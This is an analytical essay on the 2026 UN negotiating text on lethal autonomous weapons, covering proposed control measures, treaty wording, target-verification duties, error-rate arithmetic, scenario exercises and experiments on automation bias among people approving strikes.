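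States were also to ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time. If an officer sets a munition to search a valley for two hours, it should not extend the search to the next valley on its own. An earlier version applied only "while active in an operational context". The chair removed these words in August, explaining that unapproved changes are undesirable at any time. Türkiye wanted the words restored, arguing that a system may need some freedom to defend itself, navigate safely or finish its mission when the enemy disrupts communications. As an alternative, it suggested that a person could authorise the later use of a modified system instead of authorising every modification.

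On 3 September the chair used "material" for the changes in question because he found terms like "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" is not obviously much clearer. Suppose an update slightly lowers the threshold at which a seeker classifies an object as a tank. Whether that change is material depends on how many more tractors the weapon will mistake for tanks and attack.

This measure remained in the text until the last day as paragraph 36D. Türkiye then stated for the record that the measure does not prevent a system from acting autonomously within parameters that a human has already authorised, for example to protect itself or navigate. This is a natural reading, but it makes the measure only as strict as the parameters. If a commander authorises attacks on any military vehicle in a province until the weapon's fuel runs out, the measure restricts the weapon very little.

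The draft also required that people can deactivate a LAWS in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a mechanism for destroying, deactivating or neutralising itself. Because of the "or", a state does not have to provide a way to call off an attack. A mine that switches itself off after thirty days would qualify, even if nobody could deactivate it before then. The United States doubted that this measure, or the one on mission parameters, is always necessary to implement the rules on attack.

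The fifth measure would have confined LAWS to a defined perimeter and to military objects. It had been dropped before the final session, which Stop Killer Robots regretted. The ICRC asked for the stricter wording of another earlier version, which limited targets to military objectives by nature, such as radars and tanks.

In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the measures on the chain of command, operational restrictions, changes to the mission and deactivation. It also wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control".

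### "Must", "should" and "needed"

States may agree on a list of measures but disagree about whether they have to take them. South Korea regarded the list as illustrative, and Canada did not consider the measures to be existing or cumulative obligations. Ireland wanted the introduction to the list to be mandatory, because otherwise the text would only restate IHL. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" turned safeguards into options.

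The ICRC argued that all the measures are necessary for every autonomous weapon, and that making them compulsory would require little of states. For instance, the text sets no maximum area or duration, and only requires that a user *can* limit them. This flexibility is a good answer to the worry that one list cannot suit every army, and it also shows that a mandatory list would have been modest.

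The difference between the verbs is easier to see with one measure. Suppose the text is legally binding and a drone extends its own patrol from two hours to three because it has found few targets.

- If states *must* ensure that a weapon cannot change its mission parameters without a person, a state breaches the rule by using this drone, even if the extra hour harms nobody.
- If states *should* ensure this, the state has ignored a recommendation. Other governments can ask it to explain, but it has not broken a rule.
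- If human approval of changes is *needed* to comply with IHL, the result is less clear. The state owes compliance with IHL, and it might argue that it complied in another way, perhaps because the drone was over open sea where it could meet only warships. Its critics could reply that the text rules out this argument, since "needed" means that there is no other way.

The December draft used "needed" for judgement and control in general and "should" for the measures. In August the chair deliberately left verbs like "must" and "should" out of these paragraphs and described what control and judgement entail. Türkiye thought a plain description sounded too much like a fixed legal standard and asked for "should entail", which in this negotiation was weaker than "entails". Austria wanted the stronger "requires".

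A paragraph in the December draft said that states "shall refrain" from making or acquiring LAWS that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. The chair deleted it, explaining on 3 September that some delegations could not accept "shall", because it is treaty language, but that "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, although Brazil expected future work to settle the matter.

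### Testing and understanding the weapon

A commander cannot judge what a weapon will do unless someone has already studied how it behaves, so the December draft also covered what happens before and between attacks. Under the draft, states should review whether a weapon is lawful, and review it again after modifications that significantly change its critical functions or effects. They should test it, including with realistic simulations, and train the people who use it. They should also reduce unintended bias in its data and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

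In its March 2026 comments on this part of the text, Stop Killer Robots wanted such provisions to become legal requirements in a binding instrument. It recommended deleting "significant", a word that could let a state skip a new review by calling a change minor. It also argued that understanding a weapon's effects depends on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, none of which the December draft mentioned. By the final session the draft included all four, and Human Rights Watch wanted to keep them.

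A weapon is predictable if people can anticipate what it will do in given circumstances, and reliable if it keeps working as intended. It is traceable if an investigator can reconstruct which data and commands led to a strike, and explainable if someone can give an understandable account of why it selected that target.

Some delegations resisted these terms because they are not agreed terms in IHL and have no shared interpretation, as the chair acknowledged on 3 September. The objection is strongest for explainability. IHL is concerned with what an attack can be expected to do, and thousands of tests may give an army good evidence of that even if it cannot explain how a neural network reaches its results. The objection is weaker for predictability, because the December draft already prohibited using a LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate. Traceability matters mainly after an attack.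 The same draft required states to have effective ways of investigating possible violations, which is difficult if the weapon keeps no record of what its sensors detected.

The chair kept the paragraph because many delegations cared about it, and added an explanation of what the terms meant in this context. He also changed a duty to ensure that people understand the weapon into a duty to ensure that they *can* understand it, because actual understanding is difficult to guarantee. In his later summary, the measures for a weapon's whole life cycle are based on the requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances. This is a concession, because a ministry could meet the requirement by supplying a good manual, even if the officer on duty has not read it. Training should narrow the gap between being able to understand the weapon and actually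 understanding it.

Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026) found in *Human Responsibility and Accountability* that the adopted framework places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous capabilities. They called for stronger technical standards and continuous legal review of materially modified systems. Belgium had told the March session that military commanders want weapons with predictable and controllable effects, and that developers want guidance because they too may have to answer for failures.

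### Is a weapon without human judgement prohibited?

According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 version banned the use of LAWS without human control and judgement. The December 2025 draft no longer contained that ban. It prohibited weapons and uses that break IHL, but did not make a lack of human judgement a separate ground for prohibition. The European Union also did not include lack of judgement in the list of prohibitions it supported on 1 September 2026.

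Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (January 2026) criticised the draft for not making clear that a lack of human control "warrants a prohibition", although the draft did include positive obligations on the subject. The group asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, or context-appropriate human judgement and control, and had no strong preference about which term states used.

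Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the December draft had also moved human judgement from the part that restated existing IHL to the part with rules specific to LAWS. This made human judgement more prominent among the new provisions, but also made it easier for a government to argue that existing law does not require it.

How much the missing prohibition matters depends on whether the defect is in the weapon or in its use. A weapon that inherently lacks human control will usually have effects that nobody can anticipate and limit, so the draft already prohibited using it. But suppose an officer launches a Harpy because a planning program recommends it, without reading any of the intelligence. The patrol area happens to be desert with one enemy radar and no civilians, and the Harpy destroys the radar. The November 2024 draft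 would probably prohibit this use, because nobody exercised judgement, but none of the prohibitions in the December 2025 draft clearly applies. The officer may still have broken the IHL rule on verifying targets, but that violation would be a failure to take precautions. Human Rights Watch's proposed ban on weapons that *inherently* lack control would not cover this use either, because a more careful officer could have used the same Harpy lawfully.

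Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement add nothing to existing IHL. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye said a few hours before the adoption that the references do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that "must" in the text reflects only obligations that each state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the duty to review new weapons, so it understood the paragraph on legal reviews to apply to each state according to its own obligations. It also denied that accepting the text meant accepting it as customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have joined.

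States had already argued about this point earlier in the week. A customary rule exists only if states consistently act in a certain way and believe the law obliges them to. Türkiye said that no such rule on human control exists yet, although it fully agreed with human control as a policy. The United States agreed that control and human judgement have no status in customary law. It described them as components of compliance with IHL, and said that they "are not and should not be legal rules or standards".

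Russia used the phrase "human control", to which the United States objected, but reached a similar result. At the preparatory meeting after the adoption, it called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but said that states should decide on its specific forms and methods. Austria warned at the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the application of international law.

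Türkiye's statement doesn't bind other states, but the chair agreed to put it on the record. Anyone who cites the consensus as proof that all governments accept a duty of human judgement will therefore have to address it.

The ICRC also says that it is not proposing a new standard. In its view, existing rules already require users to control a weapon's effects by anticipating, directing and limiting them. It therefore agrees with Türkiye that the law has not changed, and the disagreement is over how much the law already requires. If the ICRC is right, a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit acts unlawfully by using it, whether or not the 2026 text mentions judgement. The US position is less strict. It requires good-faith judgements about distinction, proportionality and precautions, and lets each state choose its own measures.

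*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that diplomats at the November 2026 Review Conference could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. The text therefore remains a set of elements for a possible instrument. A government that uses a LAWS without taking any of the listed measures acts against a text it helped to adopt, but it acts unlawfully only if it also breaks a rule that already binds it.

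## Can the required judgement be turned into tests that a user can apply?

An officer launching a Harpy has to decide whether two hours over a particular valley is too long. The measures in the 2026 text include limits on duration, but the text gives no figure and no method for finding one. Lawyers, philosophers and research institutes have proposed several methods, which differ in how much they leave to the officer's judgement.

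### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its users

A scheme that SIPRI and the ICRC worked out together in 2020 sorts measures of control into three groups:

- limits on the weapon, such as which types of target it may attack, how long and over what area it may operate, how many strikes it may make, and whether it switches itself off;
- limits on the environment, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or putting up barriers to keep them out;
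- arrangements for human-machine interaction, such as having a person watch the weapon and stop it if necessary.

These measures all help a commander who does not know what will trigger a strike. Restricting the weapon to radars or warships excludes targets whose legal status may change after launch. With a smaller area and a shorter patrol, the sensor encounters fewer unknown objects. A limit on strikes caps the harm if the commander's prediction is wrong, and supervision gives someone a chance to correct the error.

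According to the ICRC, armed forces already limit their use of autonomous weapons. They typically use them only against missiles, radars, warships and similar targets, and mostly where there are no civilians. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception. This practice is good evidence that such limits are practical for defending a ship or a base, but weaker evidence that they are practical for a munition that searches enemy territory, where nobody can keep civilians away.

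One measure can partly make up for the lack of another. For example, a commander can shorten the patrol of a munition that has no radio link. But the ICRC does not accept that a weapon's design excuses a missing precaution. If an autonomous munition attacks too fast for anyone to intervene, the law may require the crew to use a slower guided missile that lets them call off the strike, provided that this is feasible and would reduce the harm to civilians. A commander with two autonomous weapons may likewise have to choose the one that people can switch off quickly.

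A user can apply that comparison, at least roughly. The limits are harder to apply because the scheme specifies what to restrict but not by how much. For example, a two-hour limit may be too long over a town but unnecessarily short over an empty sea.

### Assigning a level of control to a mission

Amoroso and Tamburrini would settle more of this in advance. They reject a single level of control for all weapons, but want people to keep three roles in every case. A person should be able to stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, it should be possible to hold someone responsible for what happens, and a human moral agent should make the decisions that affect people's lives.

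A graded approach needs a scale. The roboticist Noel Sharkey's, on which they draw, runs from the most human control to the least:

1. A person considers a target and starts the attack.
2. Software lists possible targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software chooses a target and a person has to approve the attack.
4. Software chooses a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
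5. Software chooses a target and attacks it with no human involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini make the higher levels of control the default, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control. A mission may use a lower level only if states have agreed on an exception for that weapon and that use, and have found by consensus that people can still fill all three roles. They justify this caution mainly by uncertainty about how autonomous weapons will behave.

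For example, states might agree that a time-limited veto is enough for Iron Dome when it shoots down incoming rockets. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that nobody has challenged the autonomy of such defences in international forums. They are more worried about the newer Harpy NG, which can search for up to nine hours and can perceive little of what is around a radar. Without an agreed exception, a person would have to choose or approve its targets.

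An officer could apply this kind of rule simply by looking up the mission. But states would have to negotiate every exception by consensus, and they took twelve years to agree on a description of the weapons. The categories would also have to be fairly detailed, since a rocket defence beside a busy airport is riskier than the same system in a desert.

The scale also measures when a person acts rather than how much that person knows. An officer who approves a strike after glancing at a blurred image is at level 3. An officer who spends days checking that a stretch of desert is empty, then launches a munition that operates for ten minutes, is at level 5, but may well have exercised more judgement. The three roles therefore matter more than the numbers, and it takes judgement to tell whether someone is really filling them.

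### The four parts of verifying a target

One of the precautions in Additional Protocol I is a duty to verify, as far as feasible, that the target is a military objective. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examines how this duty applies when a weapon finds its own targets. The paper divides the duty into four parts:

- *gathering information* about the possible target and its surroundings;
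- *assessing the reliability* of that information;
- *legal characterisation*, which means deciding whether the target is a military objective and whether any other rule protects it;
- *individuation*, which means confirming that the thing about to be hit is the thing that the other three steps were about.

In an ordinary air strike, analysts might photograph a building, check the photographs against a second source, and get a lawyer's opinion that the building is an enemy headquarters. The pilot must then confirm that the building in the bombsight is the same one. If the pilot bombs an identical building next door, the analysts' work does not protect the people inside it.

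Sari argues roughly as follows:

1. The duty concerns the particular person or object that will be attacked. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not show that the object in front of a sensor is a launcher and not a lorry.
2. The duty continues until the attack. In NATO's procedure for planned strikes, staff find a possible target, compile a file, test the intelligence, and check the law. But they may do this weeks before the strike, and what they check is a file.
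3. The last part of the duty, individuation, takes place just before the strike, when somebody or something positively identifies the actual target.
4. If a weapon selects its own targets, there is no particular target to identify when a person activates it.
5. Nobody can therefore complete the duty at activation.

Case law supports the first step. When a UN tribunal tried the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the defence could not just assert that enemy forces might have been there. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the target and found none.

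Sari then compares two configurations modelled on real weapons, the Harpy and the SPICE-250. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael that uses a camera and machine learning to recognise targets. Its operator normally assigns a target to each bomb, but Sari imagines a version that searches an area for mobile air defences and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows at launch.

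| Part of the duty | Configuration based on the Harpy | Configuration based on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the library of hostile signals. The munition detects transmissions in its area. | People prepare profiles of the target types. The munition's camera searches for candidates. |
| Assessing reliability | People set how good a match must be. The munition compares each signal with the library. | People set the required confidence. The munition classifies each object by features it has learned. |
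| Legal characterisation | People decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives. | People decide before launch which types are military objectives. The division blurs if the software later adjusts the profiles. |
| Individuation | The munition confirms one transmitter and dives on it at once. | The munition ranks the objects it finds, tracks the chosen one and confirms the match before striking. |

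In both columns, people decide which kinds of object are lawful targets and the munition identifies the individual object. The second munition's task is harder. The Harpy recognises a radar by its hostile transmission, the feature that puts it in the target category. The second munition's camera relies on shapes and textures that usually indicate a self-propelled gun but might also belong to farm machinery. The munition must also track the right object from the moment it finds it until it hits it.

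The same timing problem affects proportionality. According to Sari, an attacker cannot compare civilian harm with military advantage until there is a specific target. This leaves three possibilities. The munition could send its sensor data to a person who makes the assessment, although this slows the attack. Software could make the assessment, but nearly everyone agrees that present AI cannot make such judgements. Or the munition could break off the attack whenever it detects a possible danger to civilians, which requires less advanced technology but rules out many attacks. Avoiding every civilian *object* would be especially hard, since there are buildings and vehicles nearly everywhere people live.

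### Is activation too early?

The ICRC places the decisive assessment at activation, when the commander must be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful. Sari thinks this is incompatible with the duty to verify a particular target. If only people may make legal assessments, and nobody can finish verifying the target before launch, no autonomous weapon can comply with the law. Neither the ICRC nor most states believe that. Sari therefore rejects the premise that a machine may never perform any part of a legal assessment.

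Sari's reason is that the treaty places the duty on people without specifying what instruments they may use to carry it out. The law presumes that a person or object is civilian in case of doubt, and a munition that holds fire whenever its confidence is too low would apply that presumption. But if people could feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the munition, they would have to do so, other things being equal.

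The ICRC's position is easier to defend than this dilemma suggests. A commander can sometimes verify a general statement, for example that anything able to trigger a strike in this area during the next two hours will be an enemy warship. If the area is open sea that civilian ships have left, the statement may be well supported even though nobody knows which warship the weapon will find. A commander can sometimes judge proportionality in the same way. If even the worst possible strike in the area would be proportionate, the commander does not need to know which strike will happen.

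Sari could fairly reply that the commander has still verified only a class of targets. That seems right on the wording of the treaty, but the missing step makes little practical difference in this example. It matters a great deal on a road with civilian traffic, where the commander's general statement is true only if the seeker can tell tanks from lorries. The ICRC would prohibit using the weapon there because civilians are present, while Sari would ask whether the seeker performs the task well enough.

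They disagree less about what happens after launch. The ICRC also says that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own. Attackers must keep collecting information until launch and, where feasible, during the attack, and must do everything feasible to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The remaining dispute is whether a machine may make the final identification where civilians might be mistaken for targets.

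A technical difficulty with Sari's proposal is that a low confidence score is not equivalent to a person's doubt. Image classifiers can give high scores to objects unlike anything in their training data, so a munition might give an unfamiliar ambulance a high score as a target and attack it. The proposal works only if somebody has checked that high scores go with correct matches where the munition will operate.

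### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, a munition searches an area for enemy tanks, and 200 civilian vehicles will pass within view of its seeker. The seeker wrongly matches one in 200 civilian vehicles to its profile of a tank.

The expected number of false matches is 200 × 0.005, which is one. The chance of no false match is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. If the commander cuts the search area so that the seeker meets only 40 civilian vehicles, the expected number falls to 0.2 and the chance of at least one false match falls to 18 per cent.

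| Limits on the search | Civilian vehicles met | False-match rate | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 200 | 0.5% | 1 | 63% |
| Smaller area | 40 | 0.5% | 0.2 | 18% |
| Stricter target profile | 200 | 0.05% | 0.1 | 10% |
| Both | 40 | 0.05% | 0.02 | 2% |

A time limit works like a smaller area. If 20 civilian vehicles pass every hour, shortening the patrol from ten hours to two also reduces the number that pass during it from 200 to 40. A stricter profile lowers the error rate, but the munition will probably miss more tanks.

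The percentages in the last column assume that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one vehicle does not make a mistake about the next more likely. This is often false. Suppose that the 200 vehicles are ten convoys of 20 identical lorries, and that the seeker mistakes either every lorry in a convoy or none of them. If each convoy has a 0.5 per cent chance of being mistaken for tanks, the expected number of false matches is still one. The chance of any false match drops to about 5 per cent, but each mistaken convoy produces 20 false matches. A limit on the number of strikes would not prevent the first mistake, but it would save most of that convoy.

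None of these figures shows whether an 18 per cent risk is acceptable. States disagree on how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari finds that Norway's manual requires this to be more likely than not, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. The United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Sari thinks a fixed threshold would be a mistake because the necessary certainty depends on the military advantage and the danger of getting it wrong.

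These standards concern the particular object under attack, and the likelihood that a match is correct cannot be calculated from the false-match rate alone. Suppose the seeker recognises 90 per cent of real tanks. If there are ten tanks among the 200 civilian vehicles, it will make nine correct matches on average for every false one. If there is only one tank, it will make 0.9 correct matches on average for every false one, so a match is more likely to be wrong than right. On a simple reading of Norway's standard, the same munition in the same traffic passes in the first case and fails in the second. The commander therefore needs an estimate of the number of tanks as well as the number of civilian vehicles.

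The rate itself may be unreliable. If a seeker makes no mistakes about 100 civilian vehicles in a trial, the result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that its true error rate is below about 3 per cent. At 3 per cent, the seeker would make six false matches on average among 200 vehicles. Supporting a rate of 0.5 per cent would require an error-free trial of about 600 vehicles, and they would have to resemble the vehicles in the area where the munition will be used.

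The conditions in which a weapon is used may not resemble its test conditions for long. The ICRC says that users have to understand how darkness, weather and enemy countermeasures affect a weapon's sensors. It considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because opponents try to deceive them. An error rate measured on clean cars in summer may be far too low for muddy tractors in November, or for a place where the enemy has fitted decoy turrets to lorries.

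The rate also leaves out civilians standing beside a real tank, so a munition that never misidentifies a car as a tank could still carry out a disproportionate attack.

The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm, whose members can interact in ways that nobody planned, from probability distributions. Ordinary missiles also have error rates, so this cannot be an objection to all use of probability. It is more convincing where the interactions are so poorly understood that nobody knows which probabilities to use. A calculation like the one above would then give a precise answer without a sound basis.

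### Practising with scenarios

UNIDIR's scenarios help people examine these unknowns before a real attack. UNIDIR (2026) announced the project as a "field manual", and it appears to have been published as the *Scenario Compendium* by Persi Paoli and colleagues. The compendium contains 43 scenarios, according to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*. In 29 of them, two invented states, Alpha and Beta, fight on land, at sea and in the air. In the other 14, Alpha fights an armed group.

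Each scenario describes a mission, its targets, and several ways in which an autonomous weapon might carry it out. It also has variables, such as the quality of the intelligence or the presence of civilians, each in a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. An exercise proceeds in eight steps:

1. Define the aim, such as testing a policy or assessing a particular weapon.
2. Choose the type of conflict, the domain and the scenario.
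3. Establish the starting conditions and add national rules.
4. Choose one use of the weapon, its targets and its intended effect.
5. Analyse how the law applies, what human judgement and control the situation requires, and what safeguards and technical abilities are necessary.
6. Change one or more variables and reconsider the conclusions.
7. Compare the results across weapons, domains or countries.
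8. Record the findings.

The sixth step is probably the most useful. In the tank example, the favourable version might include a traffic count from that morning, and the adverse version might take place on a market day. In the uncertain version, nobody knows how many vehicles there are, so the commander cannot do the calculation. A commander who would launch in all three versions has probably not let the number of civilians affect the decision.

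Engineers can also work backwards from a scenario to the error rate a weapon must meet. Suppose a ministry will accept at most a 1 per cent chance of a false match among 40 civilian vehicles. On the same independence assumption, the seeker may misidentify no more than about one vehicle in 4,000. Showing this in a trial would take roughly 12,000 vehicles without an error. The ministry might decide to shrink the search area instead.

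Persi Paoli and colleagues also include questions that apply to every scenario. One is what the commander needs to know before deciding to use the weapon. Another is whether using the weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as using a non-autonomous one for the same purpose. Trials could provide much of the evidence on the second question, but they would also have to measure how well soldiers perform.

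The compendium supplies no answers, and whoever runs an exercise must not steer participants towards any. Two ministries could therefore work through the same scenario and disagree about whether the attack is lawful. An earlier UNIDIR study suggests why the institute took this approach. It found that many disagreements about these weapons come from older disagreements about the law, and that states were more interested in practical measures than in settling on one interpretation. Neutral scenarios let states compare their reasoning without first resolving those disagreements, but the scenarios cannot establish a common standard.

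SIPRI (2024) ran a similar exercise, using hypothetical weapons and uses, for the more specific purpose of helping states work out what a two-tier approach should prohibit and what it should regulate. UNIDIR took its own scenarios to the negotiators. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four early-morning workshops during the final session in Geneva, on the days when delegates were still arguing over the wording on human judgement.

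### What a weapon review can check

The weapon review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires takes place before anyone knows the details of a particular attack. The ICRC says that reviewers should consider the normal or expected circumstances of use.

For an autonomous weapon, reviewers can check a good deal:

- whether the target profile describes only military objectives;
- how accurately the sensors detect the features in that profile;
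- how often the software makes false matches in trials, and under what conditions;
- how accurately the weapon hits what it has selected;
- whether the abort command and any self-destruct mechanism work.

Tests can also rule out a weapon that nobody understands well enough to predict. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to "blind firing" and considers the weapon indiscriminate by nature.

Reviewers cannot check whether an officer will have recent intelligence, notice that a road has become an evacuation route, or choose a sensible search time. The law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and separately prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which people can carry out with a lawful weapon. The ICRC gives the example of sending an autonomous weapon after troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger strikes. A review might properly have approved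 that weapon for use in an area without civilian traffic.

The user's settings can matter as much as the design. According to reports that Sari cites, Rafael says its customers' policies and rules of engagement determine whether a SPICE-250 may attack another target if it cannot find its assigned one. A reviewer who examined only the standard mode could therefore approve a bomb that customers later use very differently.

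A modified weapon may need a new review, and so may an unmodified one that is used in a new environment. A munition may make many more false matches if an army moves it from a desert to a farming region. The best argument for reviewing it again is that the expected circumstances the first reviewers considered did not include the farming region.

Reviewers can address some of this by attaching conditions to their approval. The ICRC thinks a rigorous review should already produce many of the limits it wants. It does not regard national reviews as a substitute for international rules, however, because states disagree about what the law requires. Article 36 also does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders may never learn what the conditions were.

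A condition for the tank-hunting munition might allow a launch only if the munition will operate for no more than two hours and a survey from the same day shows fewer than 40 civilian vehicles in the area. An officer could apply this condition under pressure, and an investigator could later find out whether the survey existed and when the officer opened it. It would be harder to find out whether the officer had thought about the results.

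## Does a person who approves an attack exercise judgement?

In many targeting systems, software finds or ranks the targets and a person approves each attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that, with AI tools, processes that used to take hours or days can take seconds (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026).

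A person can make the final decision and still exercise very little judgement. Approval is a real check only if the person has

- enough time to consider the case;
- information about the target that does not all come from the system making the recommendation;
- some understanding of when the system makes mistakes;
- authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper.

Judgement requires time, information and the freedom to refuse, and having plenty of one rarely makes up for lacking another. Suppose that software recommends bombing a house because a militant's phone is there every night. An officer who has an hour to decide but only the phone records to consult cannot discover that the militant gave the phone to a cousin. Another officer may suspect this and still approve the strike, because headquarters expects forty approvals by morning and requires a written explanation of every refusal.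 According to an article in War on the Rocks (2026), this last problem is institutional, because doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether officers regard judgement as an obligation or a source of delay.

### Automation bias and its opposite

*Automation bias* means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) explain that it takes two forms. An officer makes an error of commission by approving a strike on a bus because the software labels it a troop carrier, and an error of omission by overlooking an approaching aircraft because no alarm sounded.

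People can also trust a system too little, so involving a person can add mistakes as well as remove them. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting automated advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the advice is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this identification under extreme stress.

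Automation bias tends to get worse as the machine gets better. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more errors from automation bias with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Somebody who has checked 500 recommendations and found no mistakes has little reason to check the next one carefully. An approver may therefore be least useful as a safeguard for the systems that armies trust most.

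A commander can approve a bad attack without either bias. War on the Rocks describes automation bias as giving too little weight to alternatives the commander can see. But if the software has already filtered out alternatives, the commander may choose sensibly from a list that leaves out the best option.

### Experiments on advice from machines

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, an adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then recommended an answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants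 could keep their own answer or change it.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. However, their measure of reliance on AI counts every change, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so only some of that reliance was a mistake.

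They argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in because fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft in a real conflict. But junior personnel have had training, and Kahn and colleagues found that a military sample behaved differently. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong advice in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases and the comparison group in 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

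The cadets' training may explain this, but the comparison cannot prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, all at one American institution, and had volunteered in return for a little course credit.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they count as algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high. They analysed 516 cadet trials, roughly the number of easy rounds in which a cadet received any AI advice. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, where keeping the answer does not show aversion.

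Participants had no such way to check the advice in the experiments that Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The experiments involved 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online. In each trial, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

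The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but when it disagreed with them, they reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online.

These results come from participants who were unsure of themselves to begin with, rating their confidence at about 55 out of 100 on average. Nobody told them which answers had been correct, so they had no good way to learn that the robot was guessing. Holbrook and colleagues accept that the task does not resemble how armed forces detect threats. But in some targeting work, as in the experiment, the approver may have nothing to compare the recommendation with.

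An Israeli study came much closer to real targeting conditions. Its researchers built a replica of a military decision-support system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

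This is the strongest evidence against the assumption that soldiers simply defer to machines. But the comparison shows only which source people trusted more, not how often they would catch a false recommendation. Personnel who trust intelligence officers too much could trust software less and still trust it too much. The participants also knew someone was studying their decisions, and no experiment reproduces the fatigue and anger of several weeks of war. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

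The Australian Army published a smaller experiment on a more immediate decision, whether to shoot somebody. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed film clips to 54 trainee officers, and then to 27 others in a second round. Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues 500 metres away. A person appeared carrying a weapon or something harmless, and the screen showed a correct label, an incorrect label or no label, to imitate object-recognition software.

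The labels had no significant effect, even after the researchers blurred the film for the second round. The trainees were not misled much by incorrect labels or helped much by correct ones. Many trainees shot a person holding an unusually shaped camera. In the clear film, with incorrect labels, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent when the person in military clothing held a rifle and 32 per cent when the same person held the camera. Correct labels made almost no difference to these estimates. With only 27 people in the second round, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues limit their conclusion to simple situations in which operators are confident in what they can see, so it does not cover most work in a headquarters.

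Part of the disagreement between experiments may come from who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Studies in which experts did something close to their own job found weak evidence of the bias or none. Soldiers approving strikes are more like the experts in this respect. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants who received advice from a robot often questioned its moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly. (People are not always aware of what has influenced them, so their own explanations are weaker evidence than their choices.)

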